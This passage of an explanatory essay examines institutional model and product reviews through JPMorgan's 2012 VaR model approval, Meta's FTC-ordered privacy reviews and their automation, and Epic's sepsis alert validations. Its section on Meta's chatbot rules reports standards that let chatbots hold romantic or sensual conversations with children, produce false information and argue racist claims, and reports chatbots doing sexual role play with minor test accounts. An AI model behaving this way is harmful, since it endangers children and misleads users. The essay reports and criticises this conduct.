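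The traders had a reasonable argument for changing the old model in some way. They thought it overstated risk, and Hagan pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and each day independent of the last, the chance of this over 250 trading days would have been about 1 in 370,000 (0.95²⁵⁰). But the bank's overall record may reveal little about one portfolio, especially one that was growing fast, and a flaw in the old model was no evidence that the new one worked. Hagan had predicted in his written explanation that his method would generally produce higher figures.

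### The approval

On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the bank's, and it stayed over the bank's limit for four days. Irvin Goldman, the office's chief risk officer, told the bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, that the most important remedy was the new model, which he expected to reduce VaR by 44%. Martin-Artajo forwarded the message to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

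On 23 January Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when the new model was due. Each replied to the request, "I approve." Dimon later told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk staff.

Meanwhile, the Model Review Group had found operational and mathematical problems. In emails that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published with its hearing record, the group called the calculation "error prone" because staff did it by hand in spreadsheets. It told the office to re-examine the quality of its data and to check days when outside dealers' prices differed widely from those of JPMorgan's investment bank. It also asked the office to automate the calculation.

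The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. For this model, the group did only limited back-testing, because the office lacked the data for more, and did not compare the two models' results. Bank and office staff agreed by email to start using the model, even before the review was complete, if the January tests looked all right. The group authorised it on 30 January and set no deadlines for the repairs, which the office never finished.

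The bank applied the model from 27 January. Its figures later allowed investigators to compare the two models:

| Date in 2012 | VaR under the old model | VaR under the new model | Office's normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $132 million | $66 million | $95 million |
| 6 April | $192 million | $68 million | $95 million |

### What the reviewers knew and what they missed

The reviewers approved the model even though they knew about the manual spreadsheets, the questionable data and the thin testing. They could have required the office to automate the calculation before using the model, but they asked for repairs and let the office use it without them. Neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether the office had automated the calculation. An OCC review later concluded that the office should have made the requested repairs before anyone used the model.

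The review group missed several errors in the calculation. Hagan ran the model himself, typing data into multiple spreadsheets each day, often for hours. He said he never received enough money for a database to automate this, and he did not notice the faulty results until April or May. According to the bank's task force, one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when Hagan had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the change by the average (2.5%) gives 40%, while dividing it by the sum (5%) gives 20%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The model also contained a component of Hagan's that the group had never tested or approved.

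The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the group had asked why the new model's risk figures were so much lower. Goldman's forecast of a 44% drop had reached the bank's most senior managers, and running both models on one day's holdings would have shown the drop directly. Hagan could not have explained the drop to the group. He mouthed the word "wow" when investigators told him of the 50% fall a year later, and he said he had never fully understood the old model.

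The reviewers examined the model and found serious faults, so this was not quite rubber-stamping. They had much of the competence that SR 11-7 called for, and they worked outside the office that wanted the model, which should have given them an incentive to object. But the traders were pressing them for an answer, much as reviewers of a commercial AI model can face pressure from a launch date. The bank's task force found "some evidence" that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have become more willing to overlook flaws.

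### The warnings that remained

On 27 January, the office was $29 million below its normal limit under the new model, but would have been $37 million over it under the old one. Someone had recommended cutting the limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". The portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of its contracts, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March, and the office did not exceed its VaR limit again.

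Other measures still showed rising risk. The comprehensive risk measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets, with 99% confidence. It rose from about $2 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks. When staff resumed them in early March, the estimate for 22 February was $6.3 billion.

Peter Weiland, the office's head of market risk, told Martin-Artajo that the figures looked "like garbage", by which he later said he meant unreliable. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, head of the bank's model risk group, replied that the model had not changed and that the $33 billion of positions the traders had added since January fully explained the latest $3 billion increase. Martin-Artajo disputed this. By the time Venkatakrishnan had persuaded Drew, the traders had made the very large trades of late March.

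Venkatakrishnan's reply was a better example of effective challenge than the VaR review. He had an independent position and gave a specific explanation that others could check against the trading records, but he lacked influence over the trades, at least in time to matter.

The $6.3 billion estimate was close to the eventual loss partly by luck. It measured how much the February portfolio could lose in a disastrous year, whereas the actual loss occurred in fairly calm credit markets after the portfolio had grown. The estimate was still a good reason to stop adding positions, but Weiland first asked the people who had taken the risk whether it was real.

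Hagan also tried to reduce the measure by changing what it covered. The portfolio had two books, one subject to the comprehensive risk measure and the other to a different calculation. He proposed dividing positions between them to get the lowest total capital requirement. Colleagues warned him against discussing this in email but did not tell him to stop. The bank eventually let him choose the initial split, on condition that positions stayed where he put them. This resembles scope gaming, except that the people responsible for the rules knew about it and agreed to a version of it.

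The office was also breaking a limit on losses from small movements in the price of credit protection. It exceeded that limit by 100% in January, 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April. Traders and risk managers again blamed the measure and pushed for a new one.

### How the losses came out

On 6 April 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg reported that a JPMorgan trader in London had taken positions large enough to move market prices. Neither the bank's model reviewers nor its regulators had exposed the problem. Hogan said he had not focused on the portfolio until these stories appeared. The bank announced large losses on 10 May and went back from the new model to the old one.

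In January the bank sent the OCC copies of internal emails about the model change, but the OCC asked no questions at the time. In November the OCC called the bank's management of VaR models "weak" and an unsafe and unsound practice. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) found that the New York Fed had planned two examinations of the bank's Chief Investment Office and that a separate Federal Reserve team had recommended a third, but none of them took place. The inspector general could not say whether they would have uncovered the weaknesses.

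The loss fell on the bank and its shareholders. It equalled about 4% of the bank's core capital at the end of 2011 and did not threaten its solvency. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) still reported record earnings of $21.3 billion for 2012, and it announced that the board had halved Dimon's pay to $11.5 million. One of the bank boards in Hadley and colleagues' interviews measured its success by the lack of public failures. JPMorgan's model review would have counted as successful by that measure until the first week of April 2012.

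### Would a better review have prevented the loss?

The bank denied that it had changed the model to give traders more room. It said it had been working on the project for more than a year to prepare for new international capital rules, and that the new model was meant to be more accurate. However, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's judgement and execution in the first quarter of 2012 poor. Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led the bank's inquiry, blamed "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes, as International Business Times UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reported.

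This account is partly right, since a correctly built model would probably have shown more risk than the spreadsheets did. But it does not explain why the bank used the model before fixing faults that its reviewers had already recorded. The emails also show that the traders wanted a lower figure and a quick approval, even if they believed the old figure was wrong.

Fortune (2013) quoted a critic who thought Dimon had been foolish to pick one of his own senior executives to investigate, and noted that much of the blame fell on junior staff and people who had already left. That is a fair reason to be wary of the inquiry's judgements about individuals. Its findings on the model review are more credible because they embarrassed the bank. For example, the bank admitted that nobody had followed up on the automation and that the reviewers had not compared the two models.

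Dimon told Congress that the new model allowed the traders to take more risk and "contributed to what happened". The OCC went further and said that without the hurried approval the traders would have had to reduce their risk. Bruno Iksil, the trader who ran the portfolio, had written that the need to keep VaR down had stopped him from taking as large a position as he wanted, and he took that position after the approval.

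A limit works only if someone enforces it, which weakens the OCC's argument. Dimon and Hogan had already raised the bank's VaR limit after the office broke it, and the office kept breaking the limit on credit prices for months. Weiland saw his role as describing risks, not stopping trades. If the reviewers had refused the model, senior managers could have raised the VaR limit again.

The portfolio was already losing money before the approval, more than $75 million in the last nine days of January. Iksil had estimated that shrinking it could cost $590 million if the bank's own models were used, less than a tenth of what the bank eventually lost. Refusing to approve the new model would therefore not have prevented every loss, but it would probably have helped a great deal, mainly because managers would have had to decide openly whether to sell or to accept a VaR far above the limit.

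The bank later strengthened its model review, and its board asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and broken limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended investigating models that substantially lower measured risk. This rule could serve as a simple trigger for re-review. It would have flagged the January change before anyone found the spreadsheet errors, but it would also flag some sound models. JPMorgan introduced a third VaR model later in 2012 that reduced bank-wide VaR by about 20%, and a reduction of that size could be either a correction or another mistake.

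### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the regulators wanted banks to adapt their practices to their size, complexity and the risks of their particular models. The new guidance still covers testing during development, products bought from vendors, validation and monitoring, and clear responsibility for decisions. Validators should still examine whether a model makes sense in theory and compare its results with actual outcomes.

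The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks may also need it if they rely heavily on complex models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it. A bank's model reviewers can still cite the guidance when they disagree with a trading desk, but they can't warn that regulators will reprimand the bank just for ignoring it.

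The new definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind done in spreadsheets. Hagan's VaR model would presumably still count, whatever software he ran it in, because it applied statistical theory to market data.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. A conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants appears to fall within the guidance, while an AI agent that gathers the applicants' documents and recommends a decision does not. A bank may still send the agent to its model risk committee, but SR 26-2 gives the committee no specific standard for reviewing it. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask the public for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative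 and agentic AI.

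## Meta's privacy reviews and its approved chatbot rules

US banks can now depart from the guidance on model review without breaking any rule, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has been under a legal order since 2020 to review every new or changed product for privacy before launch. The company says it does about 1,200 of these reviews a month.

The order came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. In 2012 the FTC accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of letting outsiders see information that users had marked as private. Facebook settled and promised to run a privacy programme. In 2018 the FTC began investigating whether the company had broken that promise. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had already obtained the personal information of 87 million Facebook users, according to Courthouse News. Facebook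 agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. Two FTC commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too weak.

### What the order requires

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Meta to review any new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's data before introducing it. The review must assess the risks to privacy, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. Meta must also record the outcome, such as approval, approval with conditions or rejection.

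Riskier changes need a written report called a Privacy Review Statement. Examples include a completely new product, a material change in how the company collects or shares data, anything aimed at minors, and anything that uses health, financial or biometric information. The report must list known safeguards that the company chose not to adopt, with a reason for each. This requirement is useful because a similar one at JPMorgan would have made the bank explain in writing why it was using its new risk model before anyone had automated the spreadsheets.

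Every quarter a compliance officer must send these reports, with a list of all review decisions, to the chief executive and an outside assessor. The FTC can ask for a copy.

The order is weaker on rejected projects. A review may end in a "decision or recommendation", and no clause expressly forbids the company from launching something its reviewers rejected, although the company must have safeguards against material risks. Read literally, the order also requires descriptions only of reviewed products that the company "ultimately implemented". The list of decisions would include a project that reviewers stopped, but possibly without enough detail to judge what harm they had prevented.

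In practice, the review did work as a gate for several years. Product updates needed approval from risk assessors before they could reach users, according to Allyn and Bond (2025) in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

The figure of 1,200 reviews a month, or about 57 every working day, comes from Meta's 2023 statement *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy*. The statement also mentions more than $5 billion of investment in the privacy programme, over 800 engineers assigned to rebuilding parts of the company's systems, and 200,000 hours of auditing. These figures show that the programme is large, but not how many harmful proposals it stopped.

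### The assessor's findings

The order requires an independent assessor to examine the whole privacy programme after its first six months and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti, and the government approved. The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers say, and must explain why its evidence is sufficient. US regulators demand much less when they inspect review boards for human research.

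Protiviti's first report covered October 2020 to April 2021. Swift (2021) obtained a heavily redacted version for the news service MLex and described it in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*. Protiviti thought the programme's structure was logical and its "key foundational elements" were in place, but some were much more complete than others, and it concluded that "substantial additional work is required". It also wanted stronger independent standards and oversight, and thought Facebook had moved too slowly in some areas, apparently including automation.

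Protiviti said that, in its experience, nearly all effective privacy programmes make product teams responsible for the day-to-day controls on their own products. It was therefore not strange for Meta to hand work to its product teams four years later, at least if someone independent oversaw them.

Facebook accepted the findings. Its *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) called the report a first step in a long process. Michel Protti, Facebook's privacy chief, told the FTC that the company was already strengthening independent oversight, documentation and automation.

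Outsiders can't easily tell how serious the gaps were. Swift explains that a 2019 Supreme Court decision largely required the FTC to accept Facebook's view of which details were confidential. In the public version of the FTC's later case against the company, the heading "Privacy Review" is followed by blacked-out text. The public knows that an independent expert examined one of the world's busiest product reviews, but doesn't know what the expert thought of it.

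### The 2023 allegations

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* relied largely on Protiviti's report to allege that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy programme. It also alleged that Meta had misled users about two products.

The first was Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Meta told parents that children could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved, but coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people who had not been approved. The second was a limit on outside apps, which Facebook announced in April 2018. Apps were supposed to stop receiving a user's private data if the user had not opened them for 90 days, but some kept receiving it until mid-2020.

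The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from data about under-18s. It also proposed to bar the company from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The release ban would be a severe penalty for a company that changes its products dozens of times a day. It would also put great pressure on the assessor, because reporting one material gap could halt every launch.

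Meta called the action a "political stunt". It said that it had found the coding errors itself, fixed them quickly and told the FTC and users, and that no company can prevent all bugs. According to Meta, the unapproved contacts in Messenger Kids were all friends of approved contacts, and the errors affected a very small share of group chats. Meta also said that the 90-day limit was an extra protection that no law required, and that the error did not override anyone's privacy settings. In its formal response, Meta (2024) argued that the FTC had mistaken gaps in a programme for an ineffective programme.

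Meta has a point about the gaps. A careful assessor will find faults in a six-month-old programme, and if each fault counts as proof of failure, companies will want less careful assessors. But Protiviti asked for substantial work, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether Meta or the FTC read the report more fairly.

All three commissioners then in office voted to start the case, though one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, had reservations. According to Courthouse News, he was concerned that Meta had resolved the Messenger Kids errors before the FTC issued the 2020 order. He said the FTC must show a connection between the original order, the later violations and the changes it now wants.

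Facebook had until 24 October 2020 to set up the new programme, and it had fixed all the known errors by then. The errors are therefore evidence about the privacy programme it ran under the 2012 order, not about the reviews that began in late 2020.

### Could a review before launch have caught the errors?

The errors do help to show what a review would need to include. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* gives enough detail to work out how someone might have found each one:

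| Error | When it lasted | A test that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Group text chats on Android included unapproved contacts | June 2018 to July 2019 | Start a chat with two children whose parents have not approved them for each other |
| Messenger users could add unapproved people to children's video calls | November 2018 to January 2019, and May to July 2019 | Try to add an unapproved person during a call |
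| Apps received data after 90 days without use | April 2018 to June 2020 | Leave an app unused on a test account, then check what data it receives |

The first error occurred when a child started a group chat by selecting several contacts at once. For example, Ana's parents might have approved Ben and Cleo as contacts, while Ben's parents had not approved Cleo. If Ana selected both at once, the app did not check whether Ben and Cleo could talk to each other. A group of five children contains ten pairs. Four of them include the child who started the chat, and the app did not check the other six.

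A reviewer who read a description of this feature would probably have approved it, because it was designed to let children talk only to approved contacts. The fault was in the code. A good reviewer might have asked what happens when two of a child's friends are not approved for each other, and an engineer could then have tested that case with three accounts.

The video errors would have been harder to anticipate. People using the ordinary Messenger app could add others to a call that included a child, and the safeguards in Messenger Kids did not work with that feature. Someone reviewing either app alone might have seen nothing wrong. Facebook fixed the fault in January 2019, but another error caused the same problem in May. If Facebook had run an automatic test before every release that tried to add an unapproved person to a child's call, it would have had a good chance of stopping the second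 error, and perhaps the first.

The 90-day limit would have been easier to check after launch. The company knew when people had last used an app, so it could have looked for data still going to apps past the limit, but it took more than two years to find the problem. Review before launch could plausibly have caught all these errors, but only if reviewers had ordered tests of the finished software, and a better form would have made little difference.

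### Where the case stands

More than three years after the FTC opened the case, the two sides are still arguing over who has the power to change the order. Meta argued to Timothy Kelly, the federal judge who had approved the 2020 settlement, that only his court could alter it. Kelly ruled in November 2023 that he lacked jurisdiction. The FTC then concluded in *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) that it could make the changes itself, subject to Meta's appeal. Andrew Ferguson, who was about to become the FTC's chair, agreed with the outcome. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he rejected Meta's claim that changing the order was an illegal way of enforcing it.

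In May 2025 an appeals court ruled that Judge Kelly had jurisdiction and sent the case back to him, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer again told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

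A state case over Meta's statements about privacy has moved faster. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other matters, including its investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). A judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion the following month. The case concerned Meta's public statements and did not test the reviews themselves, but it is a reason to treat the company's descriptions of its own programme with caution.

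### Automating the reviews

Meta changed how the reviews work while the legal dispute continued. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, almost all of which people had previously done. The assessments covered privacy and what Meta calls integrity, which includes violent content and the spread of falsehoods.

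Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision". An AI-driven system identifies areas of risk and sets requirements, which the team must confirm it has met before launching the project. If Meta still handles 1,200 reviews a month and automates 90% of them, people will examine about 120 a month.

A project can still go to a human reviewer if it involves new risks or if the product team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it, so the people who want to launch now do most of the triage. They may be the first to notice that a project is unusual, but they also have the most to lose from a delay.

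Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues". But the documents mention automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which suggests that Meta was at least considering going further. The 2020 order gives any product aimed at minors as an example of one that presents a material risk and needs a written report. A computer could draft that report, but the decision about such a product doesn't seem low-risk.

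Meta evaluates product teams on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, its director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not evaluated mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former Meta executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to cause more harm. As former employees, both could describe Meta's incentives better than the new system's performance.

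Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable. She thought AI could cut duplicated work and that people can only do so much in a given time, but she wanted humans to check the system. Krieger also saw room for some automation.

As part of its case for automating reviews, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that technology would make low-risk decisions more consistent and predictable. In October 2025 it cut jobs in the organisation that carries out the reviews. According to Business Insider, Protti told staff that the company had replaced bespoke manual reviews with a more consistent and automated process, so it needed fewer people in some roles.

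One advantage of automated review is consistency. Research ethics boards sometimes reach different decisions on the same study, and two tired reviewers at Meta could easily do the same with two versions of a photo-sharing feature. An automated system can apply the same rule to every project, but it can also repeat the same mistake. If its rules fail to treat voice recordings as biometric data, for example, hundreds of products could pass before anyone notices, whereas some human reviewers would probably have objected.

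Meta said in an internal announcement that its European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the European Union, so EU users may be partly shielded from the change.

### What a form leaves out

A questionnaire limits both human and automated reviewers because they depend on what the product team writes in it. The data scientist whom Nahar and colleagues saw skip the fairness section of a template would have left it blank for either kind of reviewer. Public rules can have a similar weakness when they let organisations declare for themselves whether a system needs review.

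Suppose 100 proposed changes each carry a serious risk, and the product teams mention that risk on 60 of the forms. An automated system that recognises 95% of the risks described to it will flag 57, and a human reviewer who recognises 85% will flag 51. But the human can also call the team and ask what happens to the data afterwards. If such questions uncover the risk in 10 of the 40 projects whose forms left it out, the human will catch 61, one more than even a perfect automated system could flag from the forms.

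| | Caught from the form | Caught by asking questions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 57 | 0 | 43 |
| Human reviewer | 51 | 10 | 39 |

These numbers are invented. A human with 57 forms to read in a day may not telephone anyone, and would then catch 51, making the machine better. The comparison depends on whether human reviewers have time to look beyond the form, which cannot be inferred from Meta's count of monthly reviews.

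The same problem affects audits. Meta says it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. If the auditors reread the forms in the example, they will find three mistakes in 60 and conclude that the system misses 5% of serious risks, when it actually misses 43%. To find the other missed risks, auditors would have to compare the forms with the products by reading code, testing features or tracing where data goes. Allyn and Bond give no error rate for the system and do not say which kind of audit Meta does.

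Meta could get a good measure of performance by sending experienced reviewers a few dozen projects a month, picked at random without the product teams' involvement, and comparing their findings with the instant decisions. An automated reviewer might also do better than a person if it could inspect the code instead of relying on the questionnaire, because no human team could read all the relevant code for 1,200 reviews a month.

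Instant decisions may also encourage scope gaming, because a team could submit different descriptions of the same project and see which brings the fewest requirements. Teams have little reason to do this when each decision takes two weeks. Meta could guard against it by keeping every draft and flagging projects whose answers changed.

### The chatbot rules

The people who approved the harmful proposal for Meta's chatbots had it in writing, so incomplete forms cannot explain what happened.

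In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which behaviour employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to produce false information if it acknowledged that the information was untrue, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

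Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirtation and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters asked about.

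Stone's explanation does not cover how the error got past so many approvers. They may not have read every example in such a long document. Someone may have added the examples after the approval, which would be a form of use-case drift. Or the approvers may have read the passage and accepted it. The first possibility would call for shorter documents, the second for a new review whenever the text changes, and the third for approvers with better judgement and more freedom to object.

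The limit for children under 13 makes a simple mistake less likely, because whoever wrote it had evidently thought about how a chatbot should talk to children of different ages, though they set the limit in the wrong place. It doesn't suggest that every approver also considered the question.

The error was also hard to detect from inside the company. Monitoring usually looks for chatbots that break the rules, but Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child. A contractor grading replies against the standards would have marked such a reply as acceptable, and engineers could then have trained the model on that grade. Meta's engineers found the Messenger Kids bugs because the software did something the company had promised it would not do. The chatbots, by contrast, were following a written standard that was itself wrong, and a journalist had to expose it.

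The document alone does not prove that any particular child had such a conversation because of the rules. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured but said it had taken further measures against such use.

The privacy review the FTC requires might also not have caught the rules even if it had worked perfectly, because it covers how a product collects, uses and shares personal data. A chatbot could handle a child's data properly and still say something harmful to the child. Meta's integrity reviews were a more natural place to examine that risk, but the 2020 order does not require them.

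### Who objected, and who decided

The Reuters report led to several inquiries. Senator Josh Hawley asked Meta for every draft of the standards and the names of the people responsible for them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and limit their effects on children.

In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico had filed in court as part of its attorney general's child-safety lawsuit against the company. Most of the messages date from early 2024, when Meta was preparing chatbots that could act as romantic companions. Ravi Sinha, who led child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer adults romantic companions that were presented as under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, agreed that Meta should block adults from creating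 such companions because they sexualised minors.

According to notes from a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the rules to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to allow adults racier conversations. In a March message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers of the AI group had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's.

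Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages, and the state selected them to support its case. Stone replied that they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 companions for romance. One of the messages does include this. Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with his safety staff about adults creating under-18 romantic companions, but he seems to have overruled them on parental controls. The messages do not show who wrote or approved the passage on romantic conversations with children.

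Meta seems to have had staff who were able to see the danger. Sinha and Davis worked on child safety and said clearly what was wrong. But the safety staff lacked the power to make their view prevail, at least on parental controls, as did the JPMorgan risk manager who warned about the London trades. A former Meta executive in charge of responsible innovation described something similar in another case. Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears* reported that she told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about the harm to teenagers from filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. She also said that Meta's employees generally mean well on users' safety.

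In October 2025, two months after Reuters published the rules, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. This was close to the control staff had asked for in early 2024. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version ready.

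## Hospital AI committees and the Epic sepsis alert

Meta's reviewers rely mainly on what product teams write about their own products. A hospital committee can get better evidence about a prediction model by running it on the hospital's own patients, hiding the results from doctors and nurses, and checking later who fell ill. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals have often switched on sepsis alerts without doing this. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to about half of US hospitals, makes one of the most widely used alerts.

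Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths.

Epic's model is designed to predict sepsis before doctors recognise it. Every 15 minutes it uses the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital chooses a threshold and decides which staff get an alert when a score passes it. The model comes with Epic's records software, so hospitals that already use the software can start using the model without a new supplier. Switching it on can look more like changing a setting than adopting a new clinical tool, and intake committees often don't see AI features that arrive this way.

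### The Michigan study

Epic released the model in 2018. In June 2021, as Physician's Weekly (2021) reported, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers' counts are enough to fill in a full table of the results:

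| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospital stays. Only 843 of the 6,971 flagged stays involved sepsis, or 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. An alert roughly doubled a patient's chance of having sepsis from the average of 6.6%, but the absence of an alert lowered it only slightly, to 5.4%.

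Researchers often summarise such models by their AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

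Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the study's approach hypothetical and said hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

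This reply is weak. Michigan Medicine had itself adopted that threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two thirds that were already missed. AUROC is calculated across all possible thresholds, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

The definition of sepsis explains the gap better. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A billing code may show that a patient had sepsis but not when it began. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics before the score rises, the model can appear to have predicted something the doctor already knew. The original model was especially prone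 to this because it used antibiotic orders as an input.

A later Michigan study tested for this problem by keeping only the scores from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. The model then did no better than a coin toss, with its AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.47 (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, 2024).

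Epic made a better argument when it said the model would probably have identified 183 patients in the 2021 study who might otherwise have been missed. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Finding them would have taken 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each patient. Some hospitals might accept that workload to treat 183 people sooner, especially if a nurse could quickly rule out most of the false alarms.

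Epic also pointed to a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model* that patients received antibiotics faster when staff used the alert. An inaccurate alert can still help if someone has the time and authority to act on it. The Michigan studies did not measure whether the alert helped or harmed patients.

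### Other hospitals and a second version

Researchers elsewhere confirmed that the original model performed worse than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases at the two Texas sites, that 7.6% of alerts were correct, and that the median warning time was zero minutes.

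Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Researchers published three large evaluations in the first half of 2026:

| Evaluation | Hospitals | AUROC per hospital visit | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Four US health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
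| Dutta and colleagues | Mass General Brigham, Massachusetts | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Tufts Medicine, Massachusetts | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better, and it outperformed the old one at every site when Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. It also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues removed scores recorded after staff had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the results barely changed. However, AUROC fell to 0.75 when they removed scores recorded after the first order for lactic acid, another common sepsis test.

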